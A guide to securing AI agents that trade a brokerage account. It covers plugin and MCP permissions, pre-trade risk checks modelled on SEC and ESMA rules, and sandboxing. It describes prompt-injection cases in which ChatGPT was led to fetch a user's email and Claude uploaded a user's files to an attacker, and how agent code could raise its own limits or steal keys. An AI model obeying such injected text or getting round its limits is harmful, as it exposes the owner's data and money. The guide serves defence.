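The model couldn't read the broker's database or alter the code that placed orders. That was a big improvement over an agent that holds the key and can run any command.

However, the protocol did not require the broker to check requests. The specification defined the format of a request and the manifest defined the type of login, but neither limited what the service would carry out. A thin wrapper that forwarded every request was therefore as valid a plugin as a gateway that checked them.

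All the plugins in a conversation also shared one context, so the model read every plugin's descriptions and replies together. Before the launch, testers attacking the system for OpenAI found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received. In May 2023, Willison (2023) reported a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which a web page that ChatGPT read through one plugin led it to fetch the user's email through another. OpenAI has since retired that plugin system, but the demonstration shows that combining plugins could expose the user's email even if each plugin did its own job correctly.

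### What Iqbal and colleagues found in the plugin store

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner studied 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, and a few later ones. They first drew up a taxonomy of the ways plugins, users and the platform could harm one another. They then read the manifests and specifications, noted what each plugin did and what data it collected, and looked for matches with the taxonomy. When a plugin seemed capable of an attack, they installed and tested it, revising the taxonomy as they went.

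They looked for risky capabilities, which could come from bugs or careless design as easily as from bad intentions. They counted 37 plugins with the potential to manipulate users, 35 that could harvest users' data and 27 that could allow access to a user's account on another service. Another 14 could capture requests on a whole topic, and six could take over the ChatGPT session. The study dates from the system's first months and does not describe any current product.

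Several of the cases would be worrying in a brokerage plugin:

- **Passwords in the chat.** ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote computers, asked users for a password or private key. A user who complied put the secret into the conversation, which defeated the separation that OAuth provides.
- **Instructions that outlived their purpose.** AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, told ChatGPT always to reply in English. With the plugin enabled but not in use, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English.
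- **Grabbing requests.** Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use Expedia for any travel question. When the researchers enabled two rival plugins as well, ChatGPT went to Expedia without asking which they preferred.
- **Invented replies.** ChatGPT offered links to shoes on Tira, a beauty marketplace that very likely sold none. The researchers thought that the model had probably made up the response, although they couldn't rule out a fault in the plugin.

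If ChatGPT can invent a product link, it can presumably invent a completed trade.

AMZPRO and Expedia were in the store even though OpenAI already had a rule against some of this. A post in the developer forum thread *Are Ads Allowed in Plugins?* quotes the policy, which banned manifest instructions that "attempt to steer or set model behavior".

When Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI decided that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That may be defensible on a narrow reading, because a plugin that collects a user's password doesn't break into OpenAI's servers. The researchers replied that the risks affected users and plugins as well as the platform. They recommended permissions like those on phones, and a separate sandbox for each plugin with a defined way for plugins to share information.

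### GPT Actions and the consequential flag

OpenAI replaced plugins with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. A custom GPT could reach an outside service through an action, which, like a plugin, consisted of an OpenAPI specification and a login. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* explains that the person building the GPT pastes in the specification or imports it from a web address. That person doesn't have to work for the service.

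For a trading account, the most useful addition was a field called "x-openai-isConsequential", which the builder can set separately for each operation. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives its exact rules:

| Setting | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| True | Asks the user before every run and offers no "always allow" button |
| False | Shows the "always allow" button |
| Missing | Treats GET operations as false and all other operations as true |

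OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. A share order belongs in the same category, and with a normal broker's API it would be treated as consequential by default because orders are sent as POST requests.

The default depends on the type of request, though, not its effect. Kayak's flight search used POST, so under these rules ChatGPT would ask before every search, even though a search changes nothing. If a badly designed broker accepted orders by GET, ChatGPT would offer to stop asking about them. The builder can also set the flag to false for orders. The flag therefore protects an owner from a model that acts too quickly, but not from a careless builder.

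Microsoft uses the same field for API plugins in its 365 Copilot assistant. Copilot normally asks before sending data to a plugin, and by default it offers "always allow" only for GET requests. Microsoft advises developers to set the field to true for anything with side effects, but it also shows how to set it to false for a POST request that creates a reminder. That is reasonable for a reminder, but a developer could use the same setting for a request that makes a trade.

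Companies have a stronger control because an administrator can restrict actions to approved web domains. If no domain is on the list, no custom action can run. However, OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* warns that the company doesn't audit or control how outside services use or store data.

### MCP moves the description to the server

Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant. It lets a developer describe a service once for many AI applications, whereas the 2023 plugins were built for ChatGPT. The developer runs an MCP server, a program that sits between the application and the service. An application such as ChatGPT or Claude connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, description, argument format and hints, which the application gives to the model. When the model writes a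 call, the application passes it to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

An MCP server can run on the provider's computers or on the user's own. With a remote server, the application typically holds an OAuth token. A local server may need a key stored on the user's machine, and an agent that can run commands there might find it.

MCP gives developers a place to put the checks, but they have to supply the checks themselves. Infinum's *Building an MCP-Powered Open Banking App Inside ChatGPT* describes a good implementation, in which the MCP server controls access, limits which data the app can see and keeps the audit trail. The configuration in ChatGPT is little more than the server's address and a setting that turns on OAuth. An owner could build the gateway for the share account in the same way, with the three permitted operations as its only tools.

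Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange where customers can also trade shares, runs an MCP server that checks orders. A customer can cap the size of each order and the total over any 24 hours. Coinbase enforces both caps on its own servers, where neither the prompt nor the agent can change them, but it doesn't limit the agent's orders unless the customer sets these caps. It offers no tool for withdrawing money from the account.

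Coinbase also tested how different applications behave when they use this server. Claude previewed an order and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in a single turn. A customer used to Claude's question could be surprised after switching to ChatGPT. The server's caps would apply in either case.

### The plugin returns with a new meaning

ChatGPT now connects to outside services through apps, each for one service, such as Slack or Google Drive. Developers build apps for the public directory around MCP servers. In 2026, OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* uses "plugin" to mean a package that can include apps, skills (written instructions for a kind of task) or both. Some plugins contain only skills and don't connect to any outside service. A 2023 plugin is therefore closest to a 2026 app, and advice about "ChatGPT plugins" may refer to either the 2023 or the 2026 kind.

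OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces, which are ChatGPT accounts that companies manage. It stopped the creation of new GPTs on October 26, 2026 and plans to retire existing ones on December 11. Workspaces under FedRAMP, a US government security programme, and those with an approved deferral have until February 11, 2027.

OpenAI doesn't transfer custom actions when a GPT becomes a plugin, so a developer whose gateway sits behind an action has to build and test a new connection. The consequential flag belongs to the old specification, so a replacement built on MCP has to mark its order tool with MCP's hints instead. The developer should check that ChatGPT still prompts the user for confirmation at the same points.

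### What ChatGPT can do without asking

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels, though not every app or account offers all of them:

| Level | What runs without a question | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything |
| Allow read actions | Reading | ChatGPT asks before making changes |
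| Allow low-risk actions | Actions that ChatGPT treats as low-risk | ChatGPT may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Every action the app supports | No further approval prompts |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting overrides it. OpenAI lists sending an email, deleting a record and making a purchase among the actions that may need more review, but it doesn't define exactly which actions do. One of the two stricter levels is better for an owner who wants to know in advance when ChatGPT will ask for approval.

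The standard account-wide selector doesn't offer "Allow all actions", although an individual app might. Users can also get a similar effect by clicking "Always allow" on an approval card, but OpenAI doesn't offer that button to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need an additional safety review.

These levels control only when ChatGPT asks the user for approval. Switching from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask" doesn't change the app's access to the user's account.

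Trades have a stricter rule. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user must confirm each transaction separately in a flow that the financial provider controls, and a saved permission "is not standing permission to trade". OpenAI also tells users to check the provider's receipt, because a message from ChatGPT doesn't prove that a trade went through. A scheduled task that needs approval waits until the owner responds.

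Coinbase announced a plugin of this kind on November 17, 2026. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026) reports that a confirmation card appears before a customer submits, changes or cancels an order, or converts between dollars and a dollar-linked cryptocurrency. But customers can also set up a separate custom connection that lets an agent trade without approval for each order, which bypasses the cards. Coinbase's spending caps apply to both the plugin and the custom connection.

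The provider's control of the card is valuable because the model might misstate an order. OpenAI's listing for Alpaca's plugin suggests a prompt that asks ChatGPT to place an order, but first to "restate the order details and ask me to confirm". Without another safeguard, that confirmation would depend on the model following the instruction, and the owner would be approving a summary written by the model.

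For shopping, OpenAI recommends that most plugins send the buyer to the merchant's own checkout, so payment takes place outside ChatGPT and the card number doesn't reach the model. For purchases an agent completes itself, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that pays without giving the agent the card details and runs a security check on every purchase.

### How OpenAI vets plugins now

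Developers must verify their identity before they can submit a plugin to the public directory. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* sets out the rest of the process. The developer uploads the package and, if it uses an MCP server, publishes a code on the server's domain to prove they control it. OpenAI's software then connects to the server and scans its tools. For a plugin with a server, the developer also supplies a video, five requests the plugin should handle, and three it should not carry out. If the service needs a login, the developer gives the reviewers a test account with sample data.

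The rules address much of what went wrong in 2023. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban plugins from collecting passwords, requesting the whole conversation or steering the model away from competitors. Each operation must be a separate tool with its own description, and developers can't hide other operations behind a general-purpose tool. This resembles the closed list of actions that a gateway needs, and it lets a reviewer see what the model can request.

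Developers must also label whether each tool only reads data, whether it can do something destructive and whether it reaches the open internet. An earlier version of the rules, in OpenAI's *Plugins*, required a detailed justification for every label. OpenAI has dropped that requirement and relies on automated review to flag mistakes. Developers who disagree can appeal. OpenAI reminds them that the labels "do not grant permission" and can't replace the server's own checks.

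The review process has a large gap because it doesn't cover the code on the server. The developer gives OpenAI the address of a running service and a way to test it, but not the program itself. A reviewer can see that a test order for $1,800 produces the right reply, but may not find a bug that appears only when two orders arrive together.

OpenAI scans each published server daily, and eligible changes to the server's tools go live once they pass automated checks. If a scan flags a change, OpenAI holds it back and keeps the approved description in use. This is looser than the 2023 warning that plugins would be removed if they changed, but it is probably more realistic, since OpenAI seems to have enforced the old rules weakly. The published process concentrates on the tools' descriptions and labels, so a scan might find nothing to flag if a broker changed what its order tool did but left the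 description alone.

Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI tells companies that the badge doesn't replace their own privacy and security review.

In early November 2026, OpenAI's guidelines still barred plugins from enabling investment trades, yet Coinbase's plugin arrived within weeks and OpenAI's help page now explains how users confirm trades. OpenAI presumably makes exceptions for particular providers, so other developers can't count on approval. An owner can avoid the directory by connecting a private MCP server, but then the directory's review doesn't apply and the owner has to find someone else to check the code.

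### Comparing the frameworks

The surest way to stop an agent is to cancel its access at the service that holds the money. Coinbase customers can revoke the connection in their security settings, or pause the agent's orders by setting its spending cap to zero. Deleting a skill or clearing a chat doesn't revoke the connection or pause orders. A company administrator can disable a ChatGPT plugin, but OpenAI warns that several plugins may share an app, so disabling the app as well could interrupt other people's work.

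| Framework | Where the credential sits | Who reviews the service | What triggers a confirmation | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, 2023–24 | The service's own keys with its developer; the user's login token with OpenAI | OpenAI before listing, with limited enforcement afterwards | A step that the developer had to build for changes to user data | The user, the developer or OpenAI |
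| GPT Actions | API key or login token with OpenAI | The GPT's builder, since OpenAI doesn't audit how the service uses data | The consequential flag, or the request type if the flag is missing | The user, the builder or a workspace administrator |
| MCP on its own | Typically a token with the AI application, or a key on the user's computer for a local server | Whoever chooses to connect it | Whatever the application or server imposes | The user or the service |
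| ChatGPT plugins, 2026 | Login token with OpenAI; the service's own keys with its provider | OpenAI's scans and review team at first, then automated checks of tool updates | The permission level and the action's risk | The user, a workspace administrator, the provider or OpenAI |
| Coinbase's ChatGPT plugin | Login token with OpenAI; the exchange's own keys with Coinbase | Coinbase for its own code; OpenAI for the directory listing | Every new, changed or cancelled order, and certain conversions | The customer, a workspace administrator, Coinbase or OpenAI |

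## Setting the checks that a financial order must pass

A framework can carry the assistant's order to the gateway, but someone has to decide which orders the gateway should block. Stockbrokers faced the same problem with fast trading programs. Since July 2011, US brokers have had to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange, and the rule requiring this is a good legal model for a gateway.

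### Why the US ended unfiltered access

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange. By 2010, some were letting customers such as hedge funds send orders electronically under the broker's identifier, which made trading faster and cheaper. In the riskiest version, known as unfiltered or "naked" access, orders went straight to the exchange unchecked. The broker was legally responsible for every order but might not know about it.

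The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended the practice in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. To illustrate the danger, the SEC (2010) described a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for about 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order would be worth only $6,000, so a limit on order size might not stop any of them.

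The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to keep certain orders out of the market. The broker must reject orders that:

- would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit
- exceed reasonable limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period
- look like duplicates
- break a regulation that applies before an order enters the market, such as a trading halt
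- involve a security that the customer may not trade

The broker must also restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved, and its surveillance staff must get an immediate report of each completed trade.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can buy the software from an independent company and run it on that company's computers, but the broker must be able to monitor it in real time and be the only one able to adjust the limits. The broker can't rely on software that the customer built, however good it is, because the SEC didn't want customers to "police themselves". Customers can still add tighter limits. The one exception to exclusive control is that a broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the person behind the order better, but the first broker remains responsible.

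In the share account, the owner is like the broker and the assistant is like the customer, so the assistant shouldn't be able to change the limits. An owner who asks the same assistant to write the code that enforces those limits takes a risk that the SEC refused to let brokers take.

Brokers must review their controls at least once a year and document the review. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Some firms and trade groups that commented on the proposal wanted another officer or an outside firm to make the certification instead, but the SEC wanted the most senior manager to be responsible.

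Certification doesn't guarantee good controls. The rule was already in force in 2012, when faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, listed firms' failings under the rule. Some firms had set unreasonable limits or had no procedure to ensure temporary increases expired. Others relied on separate control systems without considering the customer's activity as a whole.

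### Whom the rule protects

The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that also matches buyers and sellers. It covers both orders that people type and orders that programs generate. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), it doesn't apply to a broker that sends its orders only through another broker. It also doesn't apply to a private investor's homemade gateway.

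An order from the share account would go through a covered broker's checks on its way to an exchange, but those checks are meant to protect brokers and markets. If the account holds $50,000 in cash and the assistant tries to spend it all on one obscure stock, the order could pass every check because the customer can pay for it. The customer's own gateway has to prevent that kind of mistake.

Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC's chairman for the agency's view on customers trading through AI agents, citing investor protection and brokers' responsibilities.

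*Resilience of Trading Systems*, part of a 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading, similarly requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends to the market.

### Six checks for the share account

Suppose the owner replaces the single $5,000 limit on each order with six checks:

| Check | Setting | A failure it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted securities | The owner's list of funds | Buying an obscure stock because of a fake article |
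| Size per order | $2,000 | Adding a zero, or confusing shares with dollars |
| Daily total | $5,000 of net purchases (purchases minus sales) | Splitting a large purchase into small ones |
| Price range | Within 3% of the price recorded with the request | Trading after a sudden jump, or on a wrong price |
| Number of orders | Ten a day | A program stuck in a loop |
| Duplicates | Same fund, side and amount within an hour | Making the same purchase again under a new request |

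**Permitted securities.** This check is the simplest, but it does a lot of work if the owner lists only large, widely traded funds.

The gateway should check an order's size by calculating the value of the order it is about to send to the broker, not by relying on the amount in the model's request. Otherwise, a bug that mistakes a dollar amount for a number of shares after the check could let a huge order through.

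Checking that an order's price falls within a set range catches some errors that size checks miss. The SEC's example is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on value treats them the same, but the $2,000 price is clearly wrong.

The request for XMPL recorded a price of $45.00, so a 3% range runs from $43.65 to $46.35. Just before sending the order, the gateway gets a new price from the broker and rejects the order if that price is outside the range. A small risk remains because the price could jump after the check, and the request was for a market order, which fills at whatever price is available. A limit order removes this risk by setting the highest price the buyer will accept, but it may not fill.

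The gateway needs a rule for when an order starts to count toward the daily total. One firm suggested to the SEC that brokers count only completed trades, but the SEC wanted them to count orders as soon as they enter the market, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before any trades finish. Brokers may count open orders at less than their full value if a sound model shows that many won't fill. A private investor doesn't need that refinement. The gateway can count each purchase when it sends the order and subtract a sale only once it has filled. If a purchase never fills, the gateway should free up that part of the limit only after the broker confirms the cancellation.

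The total also has to cover every route to the market. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges. A broker can set a separate limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but it can't raise the limit at one exchange just because the customer hasn't used the limits at the others. Similarly, an owner with two assistants could give each a $2,500 limit or send both assistants' orders through one gateway that keeps a single total.

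**Number of orders.** Under the EU rules, a trading system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The owner could apply the same rule after the tenth order. Refused requests need a separate count, because an assistant that makes fifty bad requests in an hour has probably gone wrong even if none of them reaches the broker.

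**Duplicates.** The idempotency key covers retries, and the gateway already queries an identical request within the same task. This check also catches a model that buys a fund again in a later task because it has forgotten the first purchase. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes software that checks agents' actions, points out that a well-formed request may still be impermissible because of earlier events, such as a previous attempt at the same operation. The gateway therefore needs its own record of past orders.

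Brokers told the SEC that duplicates were hard to tell from genuine second orders. The SEC replied that brokers should consider the customer's trading patterns and history. An assistant that normally buys each fund once a month has little reason to buy the same amount twice within an hour, so the gateway can hold the second order and ask the owner.

No regulator specifies what these limits should be. The SEC's staff leave the dollar figure to a broker's business judgement, but expect the broker to be able to explain how the figure meaningfully limits exposure. In this example, $2,000 is 4% of the account and $5,000 is 10%, so even a day of bad purchases would leave most of the account untouched. A 3% price range is probably generous for a broad fund over a few minutes but could be too narrow for a volatile share.

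### Which checks should be hard blocks

A hard block rejects a request, and whoever made it can't override the block. A soft block is a warning that they can override. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, says that trading firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks. A trader shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order into smaller ones. ESMA suggests setting soft blocks at lower levels, so they warn the trader before an order reaches a hard limit.

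People can dismiss warnings too easily, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 with an order far larger than intended. ESMA therefore recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. That might make a person stop and think, but a model can do it in a second, so the extra step is very weak evidence that an agent has reconsidered the order.

All six checks should therefore be hard blocks for the assistant. Soft blocks are still useful if the warning goes to the owner. For example, the gateway could message the owner when net purchases reach $4,000, while there is still time to look at what the assistant is doing.

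The owner will sometimes want to make an exception. The EU rules allow a firm to submit an order that its own controls blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after risk management staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. FINRA recommends a process for returning temporarily raised limits to their original values. For a private account, the gateway could let the owner approve one larger order without changing the limit for later ones. If the owner does have to raise the limit, the increase should expire automatically.

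### A day of orders

Suppose the account starts the day with $6,000 in cash and the assistant makes four requests:

| Request | Value | Net purchases if allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $1,800 of XMPL | $1,800 | $1,800 | Passes |
| Buy 5,000 shares of a second fund at $40 | $200,000 | $201,800 | Fails |
| Buy $1,900 of the second fund | $1,900 | $3,700 | Passes |
| Buy $1,900 of a third fund | $1,900 | $5,600 | Fails |

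The first order is on the permitted list, under $2,000 and within the price range, so the gateway sends it.

The second request is for 5,000 shares of the fund by mistake, when the assistant meant to buy $5,000 worth. The order is worth four times the account and 100 times the limit per order, so the gateway refuses it and adds nothing to the day's total. Even the intended $5,000 order would have been too large. A gateway that accepts only dollar amounts should prevent the model from making this mistake, but a bug elsewhere could still cause it.

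The assistant then asks for $1,900 of the same fund, which passes and brings the total to $3,700. The last order, also for $1,900, is acceptable on its own, and the broker would probably fill it because the account still has $2,300 in cash. But the order would bring the day's net purchases to $5,600, so the gateway refuses it. The assistant could still buy up to $1,300 of the third fund that day.

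If the gateway had only the limit per order, the assistant could have spent the remaining cash by making one small purchase after another. ESMA warns about the same problem with trading programs that divide a large order into smaller ones. It expects firms to apply their limits to the original order and to the running total of the pieces, partly in case the program gets into a loop.

### A loss that stays within the limits

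The six checks still have a gap. Suppose contradictory news leads the assistant to keep reversing its decision. It buys $2,000 of a fund and then sells it, and does this five times, with the orders spread over the day so that none looks like a duplicate. Net purchases never exceed $2,000 and finish at zero. Each order is within the size limit, and there are only ten of them.

Trading costs money, though, partly because buyers usually pay slightly more than sellers receive. If the cost is 0.5% of each trade, every $2,000 order costs $10, and ten orders each day cost $100. Over a year of about 250 trading days, the account would lose $25,000, half its original value, even if the fund's price never changed.

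The daily total misses this because each sale cancels out a purchase. A limit on turnover, which is purchases plus sales, would catch it. The ten orders have a turnover of $20,000. With a daily turnover limit of $6,000, the gateway would stop the assistant after the third order, and it could lose at most $30 a day to trading costs.

That would still allow a loss of $7,500 over a year, so a limit over a longer period is also useful. If the owner caps turnover at $20,000 a month, trading costs can't exceed $100 a month, or $1,200 a year. The turnover cap also restricts sales, which the cap on net purchases doesn't. Without it, the assistant could sell $20,000 of the owner's funds in a day.

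Gaps like this are easy to miss when looking at one order at a time. It helps to choose a way to lose money, such as trading too often or selling everything, and work out how much an assistant could lose that way with orders that pass every check.

### Fixed rules or a second model?

Fixed limits will reject some good trades. If the market falls sharply and the assistant sensibly tries to invest all $6,000 of the account's cash, the gateway's $5,000 limit will stop it. The limits will also let through bad trades that are small enough, such as buying $1,800 of XMPL because of a fake article.

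Both criticisms are right, but the two errors do limited harm. The owner can place the rest of the good trade personally or wait until the next day. The bad trade can lose at most $1,800.

A second language model could catch more of the bad trades by judging each order before the gateway sends it. Unlike a numerical limit, it could read the article and the owner's instructions and recommend a delay because the news appears on only one unfamiliar website.

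*FinHarness* (2026) tested a system of this kind on AI agents for finance. The system flags suspicious requests, assesses each tool call before it runs, and sends some cases to a stronger judge model. It cut the success rate of attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, while the approval rate for legitimate requests fell slightly, from 41.1% to 39.3%. That is a large improvement, but 15% is far too high for a judge to be an account's only protection. The system also passes its warnings back to the agent, which can still go ahead. A judge with the power to refuse orders might stop more attacks, though it could also block more legitimate orders.

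Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, compared the two approaches more directly. They wrote one policy as formal logic rules, as ordinary hand-written checks and as instructions to a model, and gave all three the same facts about the tools and the task. All three decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. Accuracy dropped substantially when they removed rules about combinations of actions and about whether tools behaved as described. The test was small, but it suggests that a complete policy and accurate facts can matter more than the method of applying them. Deterministic software will apply an incomplete policy as consistently as a complete one, so it will allow the ten alternating trades every day until somebody adds a turnover limit.

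A deterministic check is still the better choice for rules that someone can write down exactly. It takes little compute, and a reviewer can test it on either side of a limit, such as at $2,000 and $2,001. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends hard enforcement wherever a policy is precise enough. Asking a model whether $3,700 plus $1,900 exceeds $5,000 would add a chance of error for no benefit.

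Deterministic rules can cover the order of actions as well as numbers. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes software that enforces the order of an agent's tool calls, for example by requiring a login before other actions. The owner could similarly require the assistant to fetch a fund's own announcements before trading on news about that fund. This would make it harder for one fake article to cause a trade, though it wouldn't guarantee a good decision.

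Software can reduce the work of writing these rules. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into deterministic checks. The checks use facts from actual tool results and the user's messages, never the model's claims, and they run in microseconds without calling a model. An owner could describe the limits in ordinary language and review the resulting code before using it, but someone would still have to identify the limits needed, such as the one on turnover.

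For the share account, the gateway should probably run the fixed checks first and send a judge only the orders that pass. The judge should be able to hold an order for the owner but never to approve one that a hard block has refused. A fake article that fools the assistant might also fool the judge, but the order would still be within the limits. If the judge takes more than a moment to answer, the gateway should recheck the price and the daily total before sending the order.

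## Isolating the running code and keeping credentials from the model

The checks on an order protect the share account only if the assistant has to go through them. Suppose the gateway runs on the owner's laptop, under the same login as the assistant, and the assistant can write and run Python. Its code could open the gateway's settings and raise the per-order limit from $2,000 to $50,000, or copy the brokerage key and bypass the gateway.

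### Which code to keep apart

Such a setup runs other code besides the program that runs the loop, which developers often call the harness. The model may write its own code, such as a script that calculates the account's returns. Nobody has reviewed that script, and a fake article may have influenced it. The setup may also use tools from other companies, which may do more than described.

The gateway should share as little as possible with everything else. A separate computer or rented server is best. At minimum, it should have its own user account on the same computer, with files that the assistant's account can't open.

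The best place for the harness is less obvious. Running it in the same sandbox as the model's code is easiest, and OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes this as convenient for prototypes. The guide's alternative is to keep the harness, logins, approvals and audit logs on trusted machines and use the sandbox only to run commands and handle files.

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, its hosted agent service originally put everything in one container, so the model's code ran next to the credentials. To get them, an attacker only needed a prompt injection that convinced Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where the sandbox couldn't reach them. Giving the tokens narrower permissions would have relied on a guess about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting smarter.

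The change also made the service faster, because a session no longer had to wait for a container it might never use. The median time to the model's first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%.

### From a restricted process to a virtual machine

Programs open files and make network connections by sending requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the code inside can reach, which matters because a bug in that kernel could let the code escape the sandbox.

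An ordinary separate process provides little isolation, since it can usually read any file its user can read. The operating system can restrict the process with Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux, and sandboxes of this kind start very quickly. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, because heavier methods add too much overhead for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

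A container gives a program its own view of files and other processes, but it still uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects every container on that host.

gVisor, a sandbox developed by Google, adds a second kernel between the container and the host. If a program asks for its own process number, gVisor answers from its own records and the host's kernel never receives the request. Some other calls still lead to a limited set of requests to the host. The extra layer takes time. gVisor (2021) published measurements of about 800 nanoseconds of overhead per intercepted call, compared with about 70 for a native call.

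gVisor's overhead has little effect on an agent's total running time, because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads take 20 to 40% longer, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that malicious code would have to escape the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM, to reach the host. Amazon uses a monitor called Firecracker to run its customers' code, and several companies that host agent sandboxes use it too.

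| Level | What it blocks | What it shares with the host | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Files and connections outside a set list | The kernel | Start-up can take under 10 milliseconds |
| Container | Other containers' files and processes | The kernel | Some set-up time, then close to normal |
| Container with gVisor | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | A few kernel functions, and sometimes files | Slower file and network use |
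| MicroVM | Direct contact with the host's kernel | The hardware, the monitor and any folders the owner connects | Start-up in the low hundreds of milliseconds |

None of these levels is perfect. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that gVisor sandboxes started from the same image can share files on the host, and that differences in access time can leak information between them. This hardly matters for a single investor, but it is a serious concern for a company that runs many customers' agents on one machine.

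A microVM is a good default for code the model writes, because a user who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice a few hundred milliseconds more. A restricted process makes sense when the agent runs many tiny scripts.

### How AI companies contain their coding agents

Coding agents need to run commands, so their makers have had to find ways to isolate millions of lines of unreviewed code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) compares three designs. In one, the claude.ai chat service runs Claude's code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and keeps files only for the session. In another, Claude Code, which programmers run on their own computers, uses a restricted process that can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. These restrictions cut permission requests by 84%.

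Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine. Anthropic chose this stronger barrier because many of its users can't judge whether a command is dangerous. On the user's computer, the virtual machine can reach only the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

Anthropic first put both Cowork's agent loop and its code execution inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the loop out and left the code execution inside. The virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic responded by letting administrators collect event logs afterwards, which isn't the same as live monitoring.

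OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, takes a similar approach. On a user's computer, the operating system restricts where Codex can write and blocks its network access by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that Codex can't edit its own settings folder, even when that folder is inside a project it is allowed to edit. In the cloud version, a set-up phase can use secrets and the network to install software, but OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work.

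Researchers found that a project could include a settings file that made Claude Code run a command at start-up, before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by not reading those settings until the user agrees. Anthropic also reports that the standard parts of its sandboxes held up, while a network filter it had built itself failed. Someone building a gateway at home should therefore use well-tested isolation software and write as little of their own as possible.

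### Denying the network by default

A sandbox works well only if it restricts access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) notes that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret file it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The usual method is to block all direct connections and send permitted traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list. Codex includes an optional proxy of this kind. In its list, an entry for example.com covers only that exact name, and a rule that blocks a site overrides one that allows it. The proxy also blocks private addresses, such as those on a home network, even when a permitted name leads to one.

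An attacker can try to bypass the last rule by changing the address a hostname points to just after the proxy has checked it. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends adding a lower-level control, such as a firewall, if hostile hostnames are a concern.

For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) allows expected sites, blocks a few unwanted ones such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

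Data can leak even when the list of allowed addresses is short. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

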